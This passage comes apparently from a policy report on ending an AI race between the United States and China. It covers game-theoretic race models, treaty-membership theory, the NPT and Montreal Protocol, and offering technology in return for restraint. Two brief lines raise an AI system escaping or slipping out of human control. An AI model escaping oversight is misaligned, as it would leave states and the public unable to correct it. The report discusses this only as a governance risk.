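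Even in the preemption case, an agreement could work if it can be enforced. In this model, both states always do better if both pause than if both race, because a joint pause removes the risk without changing their chances of winning. Real governments may doubt that a pause would leave their chances unchanged. A laggard might fear that the pause will leave it permanently behind, and a frontrunner might fear that the laggard will use the time to catch up.

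A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, perhaps because the winner has promised to share the technology, an agreement between two evenly matched states would need a C of only 0.8 to hold, instead of 1.6. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 has about the same effect, because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage.

The 15% figure is only loosely supported. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys that asked researchers how likely advanced AI was to end very badly, which is a different question from how much danger racing adds to a careful approach. If the figure is 5% instead, the range in which two level states need an agreement shrinks from 1.6–8.9 to 2.9–5.2. Two governments may also estimate C differently, but the paper assumes it has a single value that both states know.

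### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

States in a real race could speed up, slow down and respond to each other for years, rather than choosing just once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this for two profit-seeking firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, and think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each firm can develop at any speed from 0, a complete pause, to 1, the fastest possible. Safety research raises the level of capability that firms can handle without danger, called the safety threshold, at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both firms' profits forever. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

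A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but without risk. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to their growth, and costs them a constant rate of disaster, λ. Joint pacing is better for both firms when

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

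For example, suppose safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development (*g* = 0.5) and α − β is 0.2 a year. Profits would grow 20% a year if both firms raced and 10% if both paced. Pacing is better once the disaster rate exceeds 0.1 a year, or about a 9.5% chance of disaster in the first year. If *g* were 0.9, the cutoff would be only 0.02, because the firms would give up little growth by waiting for safety research.

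Below the cutoff, permanent pacing cannot last, because either firm could switch to racing and earn at least as much as if both had raced, whatever the other did.

### Why racing can continue above the cutoff

Two firms may race even when both would be better off pacing. When they slow down together, each loses some of its own growth but benefits from its rival's slower growth, which is why β appears in the cutoff. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth at a rate of (1 − *g*)α without that benefit, so racing remains an equilibrium until the disaster rate exceeds this higher figure.

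If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the higher cutoff is 0.25 a year. Between 0.1 and 0.25, pacing and racing are both equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This is Roussel and colleagues' trust situation again, and an agreement could move the firms from the worse equilibrium to the better one.

Only the leader can reduce the danger, because the risk depends on the most advanced system. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that has reached the safety threshold slows to the speed at which the threshold moves and lets its rival catch up. Both then continue at that speed. The leader gives up its lead in exchange for safety, so a government that will slow down only if it keeps its lead rules out this equilibrium.

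If the firms delay pacing, they may lose the chance to do it, because once capabilities are far above the threshold, the leader does better to keep racing than to wait for safety research to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit. Pacing would be easier for firms that also cared about harm to everyone else, and presumably for a government that valued its citizens' lives. But a government might also value a lead for its own sake, which the model leaves out.

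### How hidden progress weakens restraint

So far each firm has been able to see what the other is doing. In practice, AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. The capability becomes public and begins to earn profits and create risk when the firm deploys it.

A firm that secretly stops pacing can race until its rival notices. If the rival then starts racing too, it can no longer close the gap. With *g* at 0.5, a firm that hides its progress for a year gains a lead worth six months of development at full speed. The threat of retaliation still deters cheating, but only if cheating is detected quickly.

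The table continues the example, with α at 0.5, β at 0.3 and future profits discounted at 30% a year. The numbers only illustrate the formula.

| Disaster rate per year | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | none |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |

Secrecy is most harmful when the danger is only just great enough to justify restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. However, in this version of the model, mutual racing is an equilibrium whatever the length of the delay, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

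### What additional competitors do

Both models have only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this by pointing out that few states have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also assumes two players, concedes that private developers and smaller states may be involved too.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model with any number of competitors. Each of *n* teams has a capability that is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures their enmity.

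If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The added danger matters to the team only if it wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. Teams therefore have more reason to cut safety as the number of rivals grows, and the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(*en*), capped at 1.

The next table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, in two cases. In the first, cutting corners matters a lot and a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (μ = 2, *e* = 1). In the second, capability matters more and the teams are less hostile (μ = 5, *e* = 0.5).

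| What teams know | First case, 2 teams | First case, 5 teams | Second case, 2 teams | Second case, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger, except in the second case when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

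More recent papers differ on whether additional competitors make a race more dangerous. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if one of them succeeds. If the market is large enough, firms race even when they expect success to do them more harm than good. In Polborn's (2025) model, by contrast, the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and additional ones make the players less reckless. This model resembles free driving in that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium.

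These results are about competitors, which may be companies rather than states. If the United States and China signed an agreement but left their companies free to race one another, there would still be many competitors. The agreement would reduce the number to two only if each government could control the developers on its territory.

### Whether information helps

In the table above, teams that know every rival's capability are never safer than teams that know nothing. A leading team cuts corners when it learns that the next one is close behind. Fudenberg and Koh make a case for openness, but information is valuable to their firms because they can agree to hold back and then respond if someone cheats. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot do this because they choose their level of safety only once.

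*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, but other discoveries can make the race more dangerous. The risk is also usually greater in more decisive races, where a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory. An agreement may be safest if it proves that each side is keeping its promises while revealing as little as possible about exactly how close the two sides are.

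### How people behave in a race

Models that assume rational players cannot show whether real people would behave the same way in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies in a two-player race, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

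The player in front at the end won a prize, but could lose everything they had earned. The probability of losing it depended on how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option.

The rival's behaviour had a clearer effect. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if the rival had done so in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this pattern was statistically significant in only some analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns in exploratory work after the data did not support their original hypotheses, so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

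Only the winner, or players who tied for first place, could suffer the setback. The experiment therefore does not show whether fear of a catastrophe that falls on everyone would make people more careful. Players also had no way to make an agreement.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game and a version with three to five players. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Because a model could recall the rules and still lose track of the game or miscalculate its payoffs, these results are weak evidence of how the number of players would affect governments.

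### Agreements in role-play exercises

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about the race to very advanced AI. Teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two large technology companies. They negotiate, invest in research and take public or secret actions, and a facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 early events with 3 to 70 participants each.

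*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 later games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a "few games", and the paper gives no exact number. Even then, at least one team with substantial research resources usually chose to cheat. The facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it was complying, and made cheating harder if the parties had put more work into verification.

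Negotiations that began near the end of a game usually failed. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. No team delayed releasing its most advanced system over safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Ignorance of the danger cannot explain most of these decisions, because many players worked on AI or were training to do so, and companies often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was.

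The exercise is better evidence of how an agreement might fail than of how often one would. The facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. They built the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Players knew that the game would soon end, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations, and they faced no real harm if the dice produced a catastrophe.

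The facilitators concluded that the best chance of a good outcome came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and then making a treaty with strict verification. They also came to believe it was critical for an agreement to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, this guarantee would lower W, because the loser of the race would no longer be subordinate to the winner.

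### How an AI race differs from the laboratory game

Ideal points were fixed in Bologna, so an eager team always needed a payment to hold back. If a state is racing mainly because it fears its rival, a payment too small to stop it while the rival races might be unnecessary once the rival stops.

Restraint in AI, however, may get harder over time. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, argues that overfishing and climate change tend to turn from prisoner's dilemmas into coordination games as the damage becomes visible and countries deal with each other repeatedly. AI differs, it says, because a lead can grow rather than fade, the danger is hard to see, and the decisive round may come only once. The post also gives the main counterargument, that winning is worth little to a racer that would probably lose control of its own system. If leaders came to believe this, the race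 would become a coordination game even without visible damage.

The table compares the Bologna game with an AI race. The last column is a judgement based on the models and exercises above, because no experiment has tested these differences one at a time.

| Laboratory game | AI race | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wins by producing most. | The winner may gain a lasting advantage. | Harder |
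| Losses are small and grow steadily. | A catastrophe could ruin everyone, including the state that caused it. | Easier, if leaders believe it |
| Each round starts afresh. | A lead carries over and may grow. | Harder, because retaliation may come too late |
| Mistakes can be put right in the next round. | A catastrophe or a decisive victory may be irreversible. | Easier if leaders mainly fear catastrophe, harder if they mainly fear defeat |
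| Ideal points are fixed. | A state may race only because its rival does. | Easier, if the rival can credibly stop |
| Waiting brings no benefit. | Safety research can make later development less dangerous. | Easier |
| Every team can produce equally well. | Some states lead and others lag. | Harder if the laggard sees a chance to overtake, easier if the leader can afford to wait |
| All six teams can act. | Few states can reach the frontier. | Easier, if governments control their companies |
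| Everyone knows what the others want and sees what they produce. | States can hide their aims and their progress. | Harder |
| The computer enforces every deal. | No outside authority can compel the leading powers. | Harder |
| Teams cannot talk to one another. | Governments can negotiate for years. | Easier, if they start early enough |

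## What does treaty theory say about two parties against many?

Governments that want to stop a race must decide how many should sign the agreement. In theory, a small group can accept stricter terms, while a large one leaves fewer states free to continue the forbidden activity. *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law*, a 2008 paper, observes that people often favour bilateral or multilateral agreements by instinct, because of their political school or the office they work in, without weighing how each works.

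### The case for few parties

Fewer parties usually have fewer conflicting interests to reconcile, so bargaining is easier. Cheating may also be easier to punish. Verdier cites the political scientist Kenneth Oye among those who hold that bilateral arrangements work better when a deal depends on retaliation. If one of two parties cheats, the other can respond by resuming the forbidden activity, and only the cheater suffers. In a group of 50 states, the same response would also harm the 48 others that had complied.

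A third argument is that each additional member may weaken a treaty's terms. As Thompson and Verdier summarise it, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that a treaty with many members is hard to enforce unless its terms are mild enough for the most reluctant states. The three had earlier suggested that states comply with most of their treaties, usually without being threatened, because they avoid signing demanding ones.

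### The case for many

The main argument for a large group is that outsiders can undo what the members achieve. If some countries ban a chemical, factories can move to countries that haven't. A single treaty can also take less money and effort per member than many separate deals, because its members share one negotiation, set of standards, monitoring system and forum for disputes. And if every state receives the same terms, none can get better ones by exaggerating how much it would lose by joining.

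A large group may even find it easier to keep strict terms. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) models a climate treaty in which a single breach ends all cooperation for good. Members of a larger treaty have more to lose if it collapses, so the deepest cuts they will keep making are proportional to the number of other members. Five countries can therefore sustain twice the cuts that three can. But this works only if everyone would give up on the treaty after one breach, and other theorists doubt that they would.

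### Why self-enforcing agreements tend to stay small

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party gains by joining and keeping it, with no outside authority to compel them. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks how many countries such an agreement can include. In one example, five identical countries each choose whether to hold back from a harmful activity. A country that holds back gives up 4 and provides a benefit of 3 to each of the five countries, including itself. A country that holds back alone therefore has a net loss of 1.

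| Countries holding back | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 44 |
| 5 | 11 | – | 55 |

Only two countries sign. If one of them left, the other would stop holding back too, and each country's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. A third country has no reason to join, because it gets 6 by staying out and would get 5 as a member. With two members, the combined payoff of all the countries is 22 out of a possible 55.

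All five could sign and threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone left. A country that believed this would stay, since it would otherwise fall from 11 to 0. But if a country did leave, the other four would get 8 each by continuing and nothing by carrying out their threat, so they would continue, and the country that left would get 12. Barrett therefore requires that a punishment be one the remaining members would still choose if they could renegotiate. The more members a treaty has, the more they lose by abandoning it, and the less believable the threat is.

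In general, the treaty stops growing at the smallest group that gains by holding back. The next table applies this rule to 150 countries, assuming each country that holds back gives all 150 a benefit of 1.

| Cost of holding back | Countries that sign | Gain to each country if all hold back | Share of the possible total that the treaty achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 146 | 3% |
| 149 | 150 | 1 | 100% |

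When holding back sacrifices little relative to its benefits, five members are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, and the other 145 countries can benefit without holding back. When it sacrifices so much that it is worthwhile only if everyone takes part, all 150 countries therefore sign, but they gain almost nothing. In this model, large agreements survive only where they add little. Barrett (1994) had already reached a similarly gloomy conclusion with two other models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*.

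The result holds even if every country keeps its promises. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a treaty that deters countries from leaving also deters them from cheating. Barrett concludes that the main obstacle is getting states to join. This is less convincing when cheating is hard to detect because, as Harstad points out, the other members respond at once to a country that stays out, but keep restraining themselves until they catch a member cheating.

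### The assumptions behind the result

In Barrett's example, countries either hold back or do not. If they can instead choose how much to cut, the standard result is a treaty of at most three countries. Suppose that cutting *x* units costs a country *x*<sup>2</sup>/2 and that each unit is worth 1 to every other country. The best plan for *m* members is for each to cut *m* − 1 units. With three members, each cuts 2 units and gains 2 overall, the same as it would gain by leaving while the other two cut 1 each. With four members, each gains 4.5 but would gain 6 by leaving. Harstad shows that the limit stays at three however severe the damage is or however expensive the cuts are.

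Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, lists the usual assumptions behind such results. There is one treaty, anyone may join it, all countries decide once and at the same time, and the members then do whatever is best for them as a group. Harstad's version also assumes identical countries. Changing these assumptions can produce larger treaties:

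- **Foresight.** Countries may expect that one departure will lead to others. A treaty of four is unstable, so if one of five members left, another would follow and only three would remain. That prospect keeps all five in. By the same logic, treaties of 8, 13 and 20 are also stable.
- **Several treaties.** Two agreements side by side can achieve more than a single global one.
- **Milder terms.** If five countries cut 4 units each, each gains 8. If they ask for only 2, each gains 6 plus another 2 for every additional member, so the milder treaty is better for them once it attracts at least two more countries.

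### Clauses, penalties and clubs

Governments can also attract members to a treaty by including a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty binds nobody until a set number or list of states has joined. If the treaty in Barrett's first example required all five countries, each would know that staying out meant getting 0 instead of 11. But if one refused, the other four would be tempted to drop the clause and go ahead. The players in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, however, often rejected organisations that left anyone out. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly reassure early members that enough others will follow.

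Members can also penalise outsiders through trade. Once two countries in the first example have signed, every outsider is 1 better off than it would be as a member, so any penalty above 1 would bring it in. But the penalty hurts only if enough countries impose it, so each will want to know what the others plan to do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game. That would still be progress if Barrett (2016) is right that the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination.

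The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement, a climate club. As *Earth stewardship* describes it, members would give one another trade benefits that outsiders could not get, and any country could join by adopting climate-friendly policies. Both penalties and clubs depend on members having something that outsiders need.

A treaty's length can also affect whether countries join. In one of Harstad's models, members agree on emissions, but each decides alone how much to invest in green technology. A country that has invested heavily can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will ask more of it at the next negotiation. Members therefore invest too little when a negotiation is near. If a country stays out, the rest may sign only a short deal while they wait for it to return. Investment then falls and emissions rise, which also harms the absent country and gives it a reason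 to take part.

By the formulas in Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, this effect could allow a treaty to have up to 21 members if they value the next period 90% as much as the present one and green technology is as expensive as consuming less energy. If the treaty's length is fixed in advance, the limit is three again. The mechanism would be hard to copy for AI because it assumes that an absent country will soon return and that little is lost in the meantime. A state outside an AI agreement might use that time to take a decisive lead.

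### One treaty, separate deals or both

In Barrett's model, countries decide for themselves whether to join. Thompson and Verdier instead imagine a founder, such as a great power, that pays other states to accept limits. A single treaty offers every state the same payment, which must be high enough for the state that finds compliance most costly. The others receive more than they need, an excess the paper calls the member surplus. Separate deals avoid this surplus because the founder pays each state only what it requires, but each deal adds transaction costs, which are the costs of drafting, negotiating and safeguarding an agreement.

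Suppose a founder wants five states to join. Complying costs four of them 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the cost to the fifth varies. The table shows what the founder spends in three cases, including the transaction cost of each agreement.

| Approach | Fifth state's cost 20, transaction cost 0.5 | Fifth state's cost 20, transaction cost 5 | Fifth state's cost 6, transaction cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty for all five | 100.5 | 105 | **35** |
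| Five separate deals | **36.5** | 59 | 45 |
| A treaty for four and a separate deal with the fifth | 41 | **50** | 36 |

Separate deals are cheapest when states differ greatly and agreements cost little to make, while a single treaty is cheapest when states are similar and agreements are expensive. When states differ and agreements are expensive, combining a treaty with separate deals is best for the founder. The founder may also leave out the fifth state if that state's restraint is worth less than the 25 it would cost.

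Thompson and Verdier compare these predictions with four sets of rules. Foreign investment treaties are mostly bilateral, and their transaction costs are low because they follow standard texts and the investing company notices violations itself. Human rights treaties are multilateral. Their compliance costs also vary widely, but abuses in one country do little direct harm to others, so the founders have not been willing to give up much to secure compliance. Trade and climate have both high transaction costs and a large member surplus. Trade rules combine a general treaty with many bilateral ones, while climate treaties set different obligations for different members.

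Four cases chosen to illustrate a theory are a weak test of it, especially since the ratings of each cost as high or low are the paper's own judgments. Similar problems can also produce different arrangements. *The Political Economy of Bilateralism and Multilateralism* points out that countries govern trade through a multilateral agreement but avoid double taxation through about 2,000 bilateral ones, although the economic reasons for the two are much alike.

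Two limits of the model matter for AI. First, the founder is assumed to know how much each state would lose by complying. If it does not, every state will claim that its losses would be high, and separate deals will lose their advantage. Second, the founder cannot make its offer to one state depend on whether others accept. The Bologna experiment suggests that such conditions are useful when two eager parties can each offset the other's restraint.

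### How the nuclear treaty gained its members

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-studied case of a combined regime. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits all other members to do without them. Verdier treats the nuclear powers as the founders and divides the remaining countries into three groups by how much they would give up.

The treaty alone was enough for the first group. It offered members access to peaceful nuclear technology, while outsiders risked losing supplies of fuel and equipment. Mexico and Senegal, which faced no serious threat from their neighbours, ratified quickly. Sweden could have built a bomb, but its prime minister told the United States in 1963 that Sweden did not want one and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired one. A treaty that also bound West Germany removed much of the reason for a Swedish bomb.

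The second group needed more persuading. The superpowers' nuclear weapons protected their European allies, who therefore had less need for their own. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea gave up the plant. Later, American mediation and money helped persuade Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to join the treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

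No acceptable offer was enough for the third group. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea joined but later withdrew.

Verdier also tested the theory on the dates when up to 157 countries ratified the treaty. Among countries that had not yet ratified, those with a long-standing neighbouring rival did so at a rate 41% lower than similar countries without one. A superpower's formal promise of defence raised the rate by 71%. These estimates support the theory, but neither security threats nor guarantees had a significant effect until the analysis made an exception for the Rio Pact, an alliance between the United States and Latin American countries. Its members were slower to ratify despite their guarantee, and Verdier has no ready explanation.

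The treaty also depended on cooperation among the countries that supplied nuclear materials. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the suppliers formed a group to control exports, but they soon fell out and did not meet for thirteen years. Between 1977 and 1991, countries ratified the treaty at about half the rate they did before and after. Iraq, which had joined the treaty, employed 7,000 people in a secret weapons programme that inspectors missed for nearly a decade. Ratifications recovered once the suppliers had tightened their controls and inspections had improved. But the Cold War ended at about the same time, so the data cannot show how much of the recovery was due to the new controls.

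Verdier's model also implies that bringing in reluctant states requires stronger measures against cheating, because a state that joins only to escape a penalty for staying out still wants what it has given up.

### Arms treaties and the ozone layer

The United States and the Soviet Union also made treaties that restrained only themselves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited their missile defences, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both treaties set strict limits, which was possible partly because the two countries held most of the relevant weapons.

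States outside the two treaties later became a problem for both. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against missiles from countries other than Russia. It left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, mainly because it accused Russia of cheating, but American officials also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

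The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined strict terms with nearly universal membership. This seems to contradict the claim that large agreements add little. Barrett argues that the benefits of a ban were so large compared with its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. The treaty had to solve two smaller problems. Payments made the ban attractive to poorer countries, and the threat of trade restrictions against outsiders encouraged them to join and discouraged production from moving there.

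| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | INF Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restrained | The spread of nuclear weapons | Two powers' intermediate-range missiles | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer |
| Who had to be in | Nuclear suppliers and states able to build a bomb | The United States and the Soviet Union | Producers, and countries to which production could move |
| What made outsiders join | Nuclear technology, security guarantees and threats to cut off supplies | Nothing, as the treaty was for the two powers | Payments and the threat of trade restrictions |
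| What favoured it | Most countries had little to gain from a bomb | No third state mattered much at first | Rich countries wanted a ban anyway |

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

An agreement is more feasible because few states can develop frontier AI. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation if they expect to deal with each other indefinitely and can see and punish cheating. Those conditions are doubtful in a race that one side might win before the other can respond.

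An agreement between the United States and China would also face the INF Treaty's problem with outsiders, and probably sooner. Other countries could catch up in several months to a couple of years, according to the estimates given earlier. The two countries could therefore start alone, but they would have to bring in or contain the others within roughly that time.

Barrett's pessimism about large groups may not fully apply to AI. In his examples, every country's restraint is useful whatever the others do, so the remaining members keep complying when one leaves. If a single reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, restraint by the others is worth much less once a capable state has left, and their threat to resume development is easier to believe. A capable state would then know that leaving would restart the race. This would make a minimum participation clause that names every capable state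 more credible for AI than for the climate. The clause would not stop a state that thought it could win the race, and it would let any named state delay the agreement.

The Montreal Protocol extended a policy that the main producers already favoured, which helped it more than anything else. An AI treaty cannot do the same, because neither leading power wants to slow down unilaterally. Milder terms are also less useful for AI than for climate change. Even a weak climate treaty prevents some warming, but a cap on AI training might prevent nothing if it is set above the point of danger, however many states accept it.

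Trade penalties and clubs should work better on other states than on China and the United States. Most states depend on foreign companies for advanced chips and on the two powers for markets, so a threat to withhold these would influence them. China and the United States can each hurt the other, but only by doing great harm to themselves. The nuclear suppliers' quarrel also suggests that export controls fail when suppliers compete for customers.

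Thompson and Verdier's theory suggests a combined regime for the followers, with a common treaty for the many states that have no prospect of reaching the frontier and separate inducements for the few that could. This would probably be the cheapest arrangement, because safeguarding an AI agreement would be expensive and states differ greatly in what they would give up. Some draft AI treaties use this structure, which comes from the NPT. In the theory, though, the founder can leave out states that ask too much. The NPT has survived with four nuclear-armed states outside it, but an AI agreement might not survive with even one outside it if that state could build a system that escaped control.

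The NPT is also a poor model for restraining the leaders in AI themselves. The five recognised nuclear powers asked other countries to give up weapons that they themselves kept. If the United States and China did the same with frontier AI, other countries would still be exposed to accidents in American and Chinese laboratories. Restraining the leaders requires something closer to the US-Soviet arms treaties, in which each side gave something up and could check that the other had done so.

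## What could be paid for restraint, and could it be checked?

A government that gives up part of its AI programme will want something in return. The other parties will want proof that it has stopped that work, because a state that can hide it could take what they offer and carry on.

### What a state could offer

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis name three kinds of benefit that leading countries could share: the resources to develop AI, access to finished systems, and money. Leading countries could make each conditional on the recipient accepting common safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds places in a joint international laboratory, and the history of the NPT suggests that security guarantees could also be offered. The last column of the table is an inference.

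| Payment | Main drawback | Could the payer withdraw it if the recipient cheats? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, data and training | The recipient could use them to join the race. | Only if it can lock the chips remotely |
| Access to AI models | The recipient comes to depend on the supplier. | Yes, unless the recipient has its own copy |
| A share of the profits | Companies and governments may refuse to hand it over. | Only future payments |
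| Joint research | Secrets may leak. | Only future work |
| Security guarantees | The recipient may doubt the promise. | Yes |

Access to models looks like the easiest benefit to make conditional, since a supplier can cut off a customer. But Clare and colleagues point out that users in more than 150 countries have already downloaded open models, so many states would gain little from the offer. Chips are more valuable and more dangerous. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the United States could replace some of its chip export bans with checks on how buyers use the chips. American companies would earn more, so the United States could benefit too.

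These offers suit countries that might otherwise follow the leaders. The United States and China are unlikely to sell each other a decisive advantage, but one of them might accept technology or a better position under the agreement as part of a deal.

### Sharing technology with a laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a deal in which a leader shares technology and a laggard stays out of the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civil nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

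In the model, the gap between two states is how many discoveries the laggard is behind. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Ordinary discoveries bring in income, which a state keeps in full if it alone has the discovery and splits if both have it. Eventually one discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss.

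Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts research, both return to racing. The leader knows it will reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

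### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In the paper's main example, an ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, research succeeds 40% of the time, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Accepts the deal | Shares | No race |
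| 3 or more | Would accept the deal | Prefers to keep its discoveries | Race |

A laggard only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. The leader weighs the gain from withholding a discovery against the risk of losing the race. Withholding earns it an extra 0.45 per period for as long as the laggard lacks that discovery, but if it then lost, it would be 5 worse off in every later period than if it had won. Once the laggard is three discoveries behind, the leader is so unlikely to lose that it withholds the discovery.

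A laggard far behind the leader still races, because ordinary discoveries are worth more to it than the research costs. If those discoveries were worth much less, it would give up, and a large gap would prevent a race without any deal. A large gap is also harmless if accidents do so much damage that the leader will pay for the laggard's restraint just to avoid the laggard's accidents.

Higher stakes can make this deal easier to reach. If the loser in the example lost only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader would have less to fear from a race and would not share, whatever the size of the gap.

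These results are hard to apply to the United States and China. Estimates of the American lead run from about six months to a year, but nobody knows whether that corresponds to a gap of one, two or three in the model.

### Why sharing can work where cash fails

If the leader pays the laggard in cash, it keeps all its discoveries and its lead grows. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it would not race even without payment, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing shortly before the payments end. A leader that expects this will stop paying earlier still. By the same reasoning, each earlier stage of the deal fails, so the two never agree. One large payment at the start fails too, because the laggard can keep the money and race anyway.

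Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to return to the race. In some cases, though, only cash works. Cash payments tend to fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. The student experiment avoided the problem because a computer enforced every payment and no team could build up a lead.

Sharing can work even when one side cannot see what the other is doing. A laggard that researches in secret cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose it, so cheating is not worthwhile if transformative AI is distant enough or if accidents are likely or harmful enough. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two sides can agree that it will share one at fixed intervals. But an unlucky leader may have nothing to share, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the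 deal may collapse even though nobody broke it. Stafford and Trager test only one kind of secrecy at a time, and they still expect real agreements to need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

The deal's basic limit is also that it restrains only the laggard. The leader continues until it reaches transformative AI, and may lose control of it. China would probably have to let the United States reach it first, which is the kind of permanent disadvantage China objects to. If both countries paused instead, the leader would soon run out of new discoveries to share.

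Safety research could continue during a pause. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that a leader in AI may gain by giving away safety techniques if they lower global risk without revealing commercial or military secrets.

### Does payment reward threats to race?

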